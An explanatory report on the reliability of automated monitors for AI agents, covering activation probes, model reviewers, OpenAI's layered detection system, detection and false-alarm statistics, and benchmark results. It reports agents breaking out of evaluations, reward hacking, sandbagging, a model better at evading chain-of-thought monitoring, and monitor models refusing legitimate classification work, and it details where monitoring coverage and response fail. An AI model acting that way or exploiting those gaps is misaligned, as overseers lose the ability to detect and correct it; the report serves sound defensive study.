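# How reliable automated monitoring of AI systems is in routine conditions, under peak workload and in unfamiliar situations

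## What automated monitors do and where they can fail

An automated monitor is a computer system that examines the activity of an AI system and flags possible problems, so that people can look into them or stop the activity. AI developers use monitors mostly to watch agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and take many steps on one task. One run of an agent on a task is called a session. Its written record, the transcript, contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. It often also includes the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

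Developers automate this work because people cannot keep up with the reading. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, then had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR gave most of the reading to other AI models, and many monitors in daily use are also AI models.

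A flag is a monitor's mark on a session, and an alert is a flag that goes on to a person. Most monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, which is the share of problem sessions the monitor flags, but also the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Because problem sessions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can fill the queue with harmless cases. Developers therefore tend to run several monitors in sequence, each checking what the previous one flagged.

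### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule that compares a single proposed action, such as a command or a network request, with a list, and then blocks the action, allows it or asks the user for approval. The check takes almost no computation and can run before every action, but it doesn't take the rest of the session into account. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this became a problem with a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session as it runs. This monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

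An activation probe reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers inside the network. To build a probe, engineers collect examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, record the activations at one layer of the network, and fit a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) that separates the two groups. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) points out that running a probe can add very little computation, because the model already computes the activations to produce its output. The main expense is the labelled examples, and a probe responds only to patterns found in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, where a model earns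 its reward by cheating at the task, while the model is still working. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in the result.

A model-based reviewer is a language model that reads a transcript and judges it. Engineers can describe the problem to it in ordinary words and need no labelled examples, but the reviewer has to process the text all over again, and someone has to pay for that. Tillman and Mossing work out how the bill grows when one reviewer checks for N categories of problem. Let G be the cost of generating the agent's output, F the cost of one pass over the full text, and q the cost of processing one short question. If each question comes before the text, the reviewer must go through the text once per category:

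total cost = G + N × F

If the questions come after the text, the reviewer can process the text once and reuse the work:

total cost = G + F + N × q

With ten categories and questions that cost a hundredth of the text, the reviewing part of the bill drops from 10F to 1.1F.

Tillman and Mossing found that asking a model directly was a reasonable baseline, and that probes could be substantially more accurate once they had enough training data. Where computing power allowed, they recommended combining the two by asking the model the question and then applying a probe to the activations that follow. They tested on harassment and violence in written passages, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. None of these tests involved an agent working for hours with tools, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to long sessions.

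How well any monitoring method works depends partly on the agent being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect a model's errors and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

An investigator is an AI agent that gathers further evidence on a session that another monitor has already flagged. It can open related transcripts, query logs and run code, so its cost depends on how much it investigates. The METR inquiry, in which people directed AI agents, gives some idea of the upper end. Hall and Thompson put its cost at roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the team also had to sort some 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. No developer could spend on that scale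 on all its traffic. METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million.

When a monitor runs matters as much as what it reads. A check before an action can prevent the action, but it makes the agent wait. OpenAI's Auto-Review works this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes it as a reviewer that can block actions and that the company requires for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A check during the session lets the agent keep working while the reviewer reads, but it may come too late to stop a harmful step. A review after the session covers the complete record but cannot interrupt the agent. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's monitor of early 2026 used GPT-5.4 Thinking to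 read the tool use and reasoning of internal coding agents after their sessions had ended, and sent suspicious cases to people.

### OpenAI's layered system of October 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had combined probes, reviewers and investigators into one sequence, described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as deceiving the user, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation. The early stages use little computing power per session, and the later stages use more on the few sessions that reach them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish) are news accounts that describe each layer.

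Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends on a random 5% of unflagged traffic, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

At Layer 1, a model-based reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For OpenAI's most sensitive traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the text a model can take in at once). Without the second trigger, an agent that worked for a day before finishing its turn would go a day without review. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart on this traffic.

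If the reviewer flags something, an investigator takes over at Layer 2. It can look up what an evaluation was for, read the agent's transcripts across several context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for incidents that call for intervention, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it isn't urgent.

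Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and records of earlier incidents. A transcript shows what the agent wrote and which tools it called, while a network log shows which machines it actually reached. The security investigator uses all of this evidence to decide whether to alert a person.

The route depends on the kind of traffic. Reinforcement learning, in the first row, trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it for the results.

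| Traffic | Probes (Layer 0) | Reviewer (Layer 1) | Investigator (Layer 2) | Cross-check with logs (Layer 3) | Paging of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Skipped | All traffic, at each turn's end and each summary | Flagged sessions | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | Skipped | All traffic, at each turn's end and each summary | Flagged sessions | Yes | Off |
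| Evaluations | Yes | Traffic that the probes flag, plus the random 5% | Flagged sessions | Yes | Working hours |
| Less sensitive workloads | Yes | Traffic that the probes flag, plus the random 5% | Flagged sessions; can alert staff directly | Skipped | Working hours |

When paging is on at OpenAI, a high-priority security alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. Help Net Security reports that only alerts at the top severity level page the security team immediately. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running paging around the clock on every workload, and that the company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

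Internal Codex use is the exception in the table. The reviewer reads all of it and the investigator can check it against network logs, but nobody is paged when something is flagged. Auto-Review partly compensates by blocking certain actions before they run. When it lets an action through, even an accurate flag may go unseen until somebody opens the queue.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (its flagship when it launched in September 2026), all internal Codex traffic, and most workloads of models that it judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, OpenAI claimed to monitor all internal deployments that use tools. Outside the company, a reduced version of the monitor checks tool use by the models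 that OpenAI rates as critical for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but OpenAI's staff do not routinely see the flagged cases. On OpenAI's programming interface, the reduced version covers requests with tools sent through the Responses API but not those sent through Chat Completions.

### The chain from a problem to a timely stop

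A high detection rate does not by itself mean that a monitor stops much. Researchers at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, make a similar separation: monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want outside evaluators to test a developer's claims about coverage, about detection ability and about the trustworthiness of the monitors one by one. If the aim is to stop a problem in time, what happens after the first flag matters as well:

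probability of a timely stop = coverage × detection when seen × survival through later layers × response before harm

Coverage is the chance that a problem session reaches the monitor. Detection when seen is the chance that the monitor flags a session that reaches it; in OpenAI's system, the probes and the reviewer do this together. Survival is the chance that the investigator and the cross-check pass the flag on to a person or an automatic pause rather than dismiss it as harmless. Response is the chance that the person intervenes or the pause takes effect before the damage is done. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so detection applies only to sessions that reached the monitor, and survival only to those it flagged.

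Suppose the values are 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. Most people would be content with any one of them, but their product is only about 0.62. Out of 1,000 problem sessions, 100 never reach the monitor, 90 reach it but go unflagged, the later layers dismiss about 40, and the response comes too late in about 154. A person or an automated system stops the remaining 616 or so in time.

The largest loss in this example comes at the response stage, after detection. Raising response from 0.80 to 0.88 might need only a better rota, and it would lift the total to 0.68. Improving detection from 0.90 to 0.99 would have the same effect but would be hard to engineer.

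A layer that only examines what an earlier layer flagged can remove false alarms, but it can't recover problems the earlier layer missed. If probes flag 95% of problem sessions and a reviewer catches 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Having the reviewer also check a random 5% of unflagged traffic adds only a fraction of a percentage point. Sending traffic straight to the reviewer would raise detection to 90%, assuming the reviewer does equally well on it, but the reviewer would then have to read all of it.

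The conditions attached to each factor are easy to overlook. Coverage, for example, is the share of problem sessions that reach the monitor, which can differ from the share of all traffic that is monitored. If a developer monitors 90% of its traffic but the other 10% contains 30% of the problem sessions, perhaps because it comes from a new tool that nobody has connected yet, coverage is 0.70 rather than 0.90, and the total falls from 0.62 to 0.48. According to Diario TI, the July break-in began in evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors, so coverage there was zero. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors on, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape.

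To prevent damage, a response must take less time than the agent needs to cause it. The response time includes the wait until the next check, the time for review and investigation, the time to reach a person and the time that person takes to act. If checks are 30 minutes apart, a problem that starts at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. If paging takes another 15 minutes, it takes 30 minutes on average and 45 at most before anyone looks, not counting any review before the initial alert. That is fast enough for a break-in that unfolds over a day but much too slow for a command that deletes a database. Only a check before the action or an automatic pause can prevent damage that quick.

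Outsiders cannot calculate an overall detection rate for OpenAI's monitoring system. The calculation requires four factors, each measured on the right group of sessions, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October description of the system gives no detection rates.

### Routine conditions, surges and novelty

The four factors vary. Conditions are routine when the monitors and staff can keep up with the incoming sessions and flags, and when the agents, tasks, tools and behaviour resemble those the developer used to build and test the monitor. Most published measurements cover conditions close to these.

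A surge is a period in which sessions or flags arrive faster than usual, possibly faster than the system can review them. Response slows first, because alerts wait in a queue while the agent carries on. If the monitor runs out of capacity and fails open, agents continue unwatched and coverage falls. If it fails closed, the agents stop, which protects coverage but delays everyone's work. Survival drops when hurried investigators or staff dismiss flags that they would have pursued on a quiet day. Detection when seen may not change, since a backlog doesn't affect how well a reviewer reads a given transcript. It does change if the operators raise the threshold to reduce the number of flags, or switch to a weaker reviewer to save computing power. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on its sister models Terra and Luna, although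 OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol, which accounts for part of the gap.

Novelty is behaviour, tasks, tools or agent models unlike those that the monitor was built and tested on. It mainly affects detection, because the probe's labelled examples do not include the new behaviour and the reviewer's instructions do not describe it. Coverage can also fall when a new tool sends its activity by a route that nobody has connected to the monitor. An investigator with no earlier case to compare may mistake a new problem for a harmless new task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* identifies as a central research question how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations. More testing before release helps only up to a point, since some failures, which researchers at OpenAI call "unknown unknowns", appear only in the full range of real use.

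OpenAI discovered unwanted behaviour in its long-running model during limited internal use; its existing tests had not revealed it. A new model can also be harder to monitor than its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. New behaviour can also appear before launch, because reinforcement learning changes the agent continually while the monitor may stay the same. OpenAI tracks the monitor's flags across training steps to spot such behaviour as it emerges.

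Surges in workload and unfamiliar situations often come together because they share a cause. When a developer releases a new model, usage rises as people rush to try it, and the model behaves in ways its predecessor did not. A new kind of task has the same effects on a smaller scale. Unfamiliar work can also cause a surge of flags with no rise in sessions, if the monitor keeps mistaking harmless work for trouble. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious and has been tuning them since to reduce needless interruptions. Limiting access, as OpenAI did with that model, at least means that unfamiliar behaviour appears while the volume is still low enough for people to study it.

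Some invented values give a feel for the sizes involved:

| Conditions | Coverage | Detection when seen | Survival | Response | Timely stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Surge | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Novelty | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Surge and novelty | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The detection rate in the surge row is the same as in routine conditions, but the chance of a timely stop has fallen by nearly half. A developer who tracked only the detection rate on a fixed set of test transcripts would miss this drop.

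## Measuring detection and false alarms in routine conditions

To measure how reliable a monitor is, developers first define what counts as a problem, then collect sessions and have people label each one as a problem or harmless. They run the monitor on these sessions to score them and choose the score at which a session is flagged. They then report the miss rate (the share of problem sessions left unflagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions flagged), with the uncertainty in each. Both rates are needed because a monitor could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging every session.

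### Defining and labelling problems

A definition of the behaviour a monitor should detect must state whether failed attempts count. In MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts covering 403 software and research tasks and 21 models, METR (2025) counts attempts whether or not they succeed. METR could not define success for many of the behaviours, and it also wanted to see failed attempts because later models may succeed where current ones fail. A developer who cares only about damage done could reasonably exclude failed attempts, which would change the same monitor's detection rate.

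The definition also has to separate misconduct from poor work. Some agents in MALT used only half their token budget before giving up on tasks that other models had completed. This could be sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) or bad judgement, so METR labelled giving up separately.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity by controlling how the samples were created. Its 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs, each with a problem response and a harmless response to the same request. For sycophancy, where a model gives in to a suggestion in the prompt, the team kept a sample only if the same model answered correctly without the suggestion and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, where a model meets the letter of a test or scoring rule without doing the task, the team kept the label only if two reviewers,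 both PhD students, agreed that the model was gaming the task.

Requiring labelers to agree gives clean labels, but it removes the cases that people find hard, and a monitor may find them hard too. Suppose two people label 1,000 sessions. Each marks 100 as problems, but they agree on only 50 of those, so the rule would remove the 100 sessions that only one of them marked. They agree on the other 900, or 90%, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement because both call most sessions harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

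Suppose the monitor flags 48 of the 50 sessions that both labellers marked as problems and 50 of the 100 that only one did. Its detection rate is 96% if only the agreed cases count and 65% if the disputed ones count too. The report should give both figures and the number of disputed sessions. A third labeller can break ties, but if the disputes come from a vague definition, the definition needs rewriting first.

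Problem sessions are hard to find. METR searched for them using suspiciously high scores, keywords such as "cheating" and "exploit", and some automated classification, and people then checked every result. This produced 103 natural examples of reward hacking. Such a search finds conspicuous cases more easily than subtle ones, so detection rates measured on these examples may be too high.

METR found no natural examples of the more severe kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model remove those mentions. The resulting 1,505 transcripts make it possible to test a monitor, though METR warns that many are more obvious than real sabotage would be.

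Harmless sessions are plentiful, but people still have to check that they are harmless. METR's reviewers confirmed 1,014 as harmless and left another 8,229 unreviewed, of which METR expects about 6%, or roughly 490, to be mislabeled. A perfect monitor would flag all the mislabeled transcripts and appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, so METR tested its monitors only on reviewed transcripts. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.5% requires labels with an error rate far below 0.5%, which can be achieved with relatively little effort by having people read every "harmless" session that the monitor flags.

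### From error rates to a daily workload

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 sessions a day, of which 20 contain a problem, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The monitor flags 18 of the 20 problem sessions and about 500 of the 99,980 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that contain a problem, is therefore 18 out of about 518, or 3.5%.

The general formula is:

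precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain a problem, here 0.02%. With the monitor unchanged, precision depends heavily on it:

| Base rate | Problem sessions per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 3.5% |
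| 0.002% | 2 | 0.4% |

Benchmarks such as AutoMonitor-Bench have equal numbers of problem samples and harmless ones, as in the top row of the table. Precision measured on such a set doesn't predict what share of the alerts staff review will be real problems. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate still apply as long as the sessions are of the same kind, and the developer can combine them with an estimate of the real base rate to estimate that share.

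If a person needs 20 minutes per flag, 518 flags take about 173 hours, or the full working day of more than 20 people. If an investigator first screened the flags and passed on 95% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones, people would review about 37 cases, of which 17 would be real problems. That would take them about 12 hours.

The investigator also dismisses about one real problem a day, in addition to the two the monitor misses, so together they detect 85.5% of problems. The investigator's 4% false alarm rate must be measured on flagged sessions, because the 500 false alarms are the harmless sessions that look most like problems. An investigator that clears 96% of these would clear nearly all of a random sample of sessions, so testing it on a random sample would make it seem better than it is.

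### Choosing a threshold

How far a developer can lower the threshold depends on how much its staff can review. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. A 5% rate would produce at most 50 false alarms in an evaluation of 1,000 transcripts, but up to 5,000 a day for the developer with 100,000 daily sessions.

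The table shows four possible thresholds for the monitor in the example, with invented but plausible detection rates. The last column shows the number of extra false alarms for each extra problem caught, compared with the row above.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Problems caught per day | False alarms per day | Extra false alarms per extra problem caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76% | 15.2 | 100 | – |
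| 0.5% | 90% | 18.0 | 500 | about 140 |
| 1% | 93% | 18.7 | 1,000 | about 730 |
| 5% | 98% | 19.5 | 5,000 | about 4,700 |

The developer should use the last column to choose a threshold. If catching one more problem is worth reading 500 false alarms, the developer should lower the threshold to the 0.5% row but not to the 1% row. If an investigator screens alerts before people read them, each false alarm takes less of their time, so a threshold chosen for a queue that goes straight to people will be too strict.

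Some monitors give developers little choice of threshold. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10 and found that most models rarely used the values in between. If 0.3% of harmless sessions get a 10, the false-alarm rate cannot go below 0.3% unless the monitor flags nothing. If a monitor answers only yes or no, its developer has no threshold to set and must change the prompt or the model to adjust it.

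Developers should not report error rates from the same sessions they used to choose the threshold. A developer who tries 50 thresholds and keeps the best will have picked one that did well partly by chance on those sessions. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the labelled set and measure the error rates on the rest.

### Very low false-alarm rates

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problem session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

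AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but a developer whose problems are rare can only use a monitor at very low false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates below 0.5% together contribute at most 0.005 to the AUROC. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of problems at these low rates. Suppose monitor A gives 80% of problem sessions a higher score than any harmless session and scores the remaining 20% no better than chance. Monitor B's detection rate rises steadily from zero and reaches 100% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, A catches 80% of problem sessions and B catches 2.5%. With 20 problem sessions a day, A catches 16 a day and B catches one every two days on average.

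METR's best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for detecting reward hacking and 0.91 for detecting sandbagging. METR concluded that the monitors could be useful where people have time to check some false alarms, but need a lot of improvement where people do not.

Measuring the left end of the curve directly takes many harmless sessions. In a test with 1,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a single session. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead extrapolates from higher rates by fitting a straight line on logit axes. The logit stretches out the region near 0 and the region near 1:

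logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fitted line is then:

logit(detection rate) = a + b × logit(false-alarm rate)

This relation holds exactly if the scores of harmless sessions and of problem sessions each follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The slope b is the spread of the harmless scores divided by the spread of the problem scores. In the table of thresholds above, a is 5.64 and b is 0.65. A developer who had measured only the 5% and 1% rows could draw a line through them and predict a detection rate of about 76% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

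Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors. If the test had measured 91% detection in the 1% row instead of 93%, a difference of two or three transcripts in a hundred, the predicted detection at 0.1% would fall from 76% to 59%. Fitting the line to many thresholds helps somewhat, but the same few sessions influence all of them.

The straight-line fit fails when the sessions are a mixture of different kinds. If a tenth of the problem sessions leave no trace in the transcript, detection levels off near 90% as the threshold falls, and the line bends. Some harmless sessions, such as security tests that a user has authorised, may also look exactly like misconduct. If these make up 0.2% of harmless traffic and all get high scores, the detection rate can fall sharply when the developer raises the threshold to bring the false-alarm rate below 0.2%. Measurements at false-alarm rates of 1%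 and 5% don't reveal this drop. Mislabelled sessions have the same effect, and coarse scores such as those METR saw leave too few points for a fit. An extrapolated rate is good enough for comparing designs early on. Before launch, the developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on unlabelled live traffic and counting the flags, since problems are so rare that nearly all flags are false alarms.

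### How much a test can prove

Suppose a monitor catches all 100 problem sessions in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n sessions is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

For 100 sessions m is 3.0%.

| Problem sessions tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
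|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 20 problem sessions a day, a monitor with a 3% miss rate would miss about 220 problems a year. The 3% figure is a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval that many papers report reaches 3.6% for 100 sessions with the exact method.

Most tests find that the monitor misses some problem sessions. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 has a detection rate somewhere between about 83% and 94%. The false-alarm rate matters more for the workload, and small sets of harmless sessions give only a rough estimate of it. If a monitor flagged 5 of METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts, its measured rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.16% to 1.15%. At 100,000 sessions a day, that would mean between 160 and 1,150 false alarms a day. Narrowing the interval to 0.4–0.6% would take about 19,000 harmless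 sessions.

All these calculations assume that test sessions are independent, but often they are not. One hundred transcripts of agents cheating in the same way on five tasks provide far less information than one hundred from different tasks. The common solution is a bootstrap, in which the analyst draws whole tasks at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the error rates, and does this thousands of times to see how much they vary. METR's 95% interval for the AUROC of o4-mini, one of its weaker monitors, ran from 0.79 to 0.89, and METR attributed such noise to the small number of reward-hacking examples.

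Confidence limits cover only sampling error, so they do not account for wrong labels or for a test set that is easier than live traffic.

### OpenAI's g-mean²

The F1 score, a standard summary metric in machine learning, combines the detection rate with precision and therefore changes with the base rate. The monitor in the running example has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set and 0.07 on live traffic. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that this makes F1 awkward for comparing AI models, because a model that misbehaves more often can get a different F1 even if its misbehaviour is no easier to detect.

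Researchers at OpenAI proposed g-mean² in 2025 to avoid this. In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, it is a product:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The running example scores 0.90 × 0.995, or about 0.90, whatever the base rate. OpenAI uses the measure mainly to track how well a monitor can judge a model from its chain of thought, and publishes results with new models. The measure is a poor guide to running a monitor, because one with a detection rate of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would also score 0.90 but raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

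Many of OpenAI's tests are interventions. The researchers put a hint towards one answer into a question, run the model many times with and without it, and ask the monitor to tell from the chain of thought whether the hint influenced the answer. When the model gives the hinted answer, nobody knows whether it would have given that answer anyway, so no single response has a certain label. The formula works around this by using frequencies, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out. Let p₁ be the share of hinted answers when the hint is present and p₀ the share when it is absent. The share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is at least:

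R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Let f be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. The detection term is f / R, with a maximum of 1, and the full score is:

g-mean² = min(1, f / R) × √(S₀ × S₁)

S₀ is the share of responses that the monitor leaves unflagged when there was no hint. S₁ is the share it leaves unflagged when there was a hint but the model answered differently. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) keeps S₀ and S₁ separate because responses without any hint are easy to clear, and in a pooled average they could offset a monitor's repeated failures on the harder ones.

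Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. R is then 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, the detection term is 0.80. If S₀ is 0.98 and S₁ is 0.90, g-mean² is 0.75.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) objects that this detection term is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor flags. Of 100 hinted answers in the example, the hint caused 75, and the model would have given the other 25 anyway. The monitor flags 60. If all 60 are among the 75, as the formula assumes, it has caught 80% of the hint-caused answers. If the 60 include all 25 of the others, it has caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%, and the score would be 0.44 instead of 0.75. More samples cannot remove this uncertainty, because it is about which answers the hint caused. It disappears only if the model never gives the hinted answer without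 the hint.

*Learning to Be Monitored* therefore calculates a second score from the lower bound and checks whether an improvement appears in both scores. The objection seems right, and it matters most where hints have weak effects. When R is small, a monitor can get a perfect detection score by flagging a small fraction of answers, possibly the wrong ones. This problem doesn't arise in outcome tests, where the model's output itself shows whether it cheated.

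Chance can also distort the score. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team had kept every question on which the hint seemed to have a positive effect. With 30 runs per condition, about half the questions on which the hint has no effect will seem to show a positive one. Requiring a statistically significant effect removes many of these, but the ones that remain have passed by luck, and their effects look larger than they are. The team now uses 60% of the runs to select questions and the other 40% to score them, for the same reason that one should choose a threshold on some sessions and measure its performance on others.

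The correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings. During a long reinforcement learning run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on the questions in a sandbagging test, so g-mean² was measuring noise. The score had appeared to drop, as if the model's reasoning were becoming harder to monitor. With the new filter, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a result. OpenAI leaves out an intervention result when fewer than 10% of questions qualify, and any other result when there are fewer than three problem cases. Three is a very low minimum, because a monitor that catches all three could still miss well over half of problem cases overall.

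Papers also calculate g-mean² in different ways. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses the plain product and *Learning to Be Monitored* uses S₁ alone, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Reporting the product's factors alongside it mostly solves this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* does this, so readers can see that its low scores came from missed cases rather than false alarms.

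### Results on AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, and mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Each monitor received a request and a response and labelled the response as containing misbehaviour or not. Their benchmark has 1,172 samples on safety and permission violations, 962 on sycophancy and bias, and 876 on specification gaming.

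The models' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54), and some models did worse than others on both. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the best balanced.

For four of the models, Yang and colleagues compared three prompts. One asked for a bare verdict, one also asked for quoted evidence, and one included a few labelled examples. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate:

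| Monitor | Bare verdict | With evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other. When the prompt asked for evidence, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash all had lower miss rates, but their false-alarm rates rose by more than their miss rates fell. Models told to look for quotable evidence apparently find it in harmless text too. Both error rates fell for Qwen3-14B, however, so it is worth testing a prompt on the model that will use it.

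The overall figures also combine very different results for different kinds of problem. With the bare-verdict prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations and wrongly flagged 47% of their harmless counterparts. For sycophancy and bias, it missed 33% and wrongly flagged 21%. A developer worried about one kind of problem needs the figures for that kind, especially because training a small monitor on one category did not reliably improve its results on the others.

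A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 30% to 60% would be useless on live traffic, where it would raise tens of thousands of false flags a day. Ordinary traffic would probably produce far fewer false alarms than the benchmark does. In many of the benchmark's pairs, the harmless response answers a request written to tempt a model into misbehaving, and a monitor could easily mistake the request for misbehavior. Most samples are also much shorter than an agent's session, and newer monitors are more capable than these four. The benchmark is therefore better suited to comparing monitors and prompts than to predicting workloads.

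### Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in October 2026, using METR's transcripts and a prompt close to METR's to keep the results comparable. The monitors were GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson added a second set of transcripts, which showed risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

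Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals. In a live system, a refusal leaves a session unreviewed, so a test should count refusals on problem sessions as misses.

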